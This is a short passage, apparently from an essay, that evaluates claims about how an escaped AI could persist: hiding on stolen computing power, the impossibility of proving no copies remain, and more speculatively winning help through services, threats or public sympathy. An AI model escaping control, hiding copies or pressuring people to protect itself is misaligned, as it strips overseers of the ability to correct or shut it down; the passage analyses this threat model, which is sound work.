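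The points about secrecy and the problem of proof are better supported. Criminals already use other people's computing power without their knowledge, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a file has no other copies. The effects of services, threats and sympathy are much more speculative, because they depend on what an escaped AI could do and on how people would behave with a large reward on offer and a real risk of prison, neither of which the GPT-4o protesters faced.
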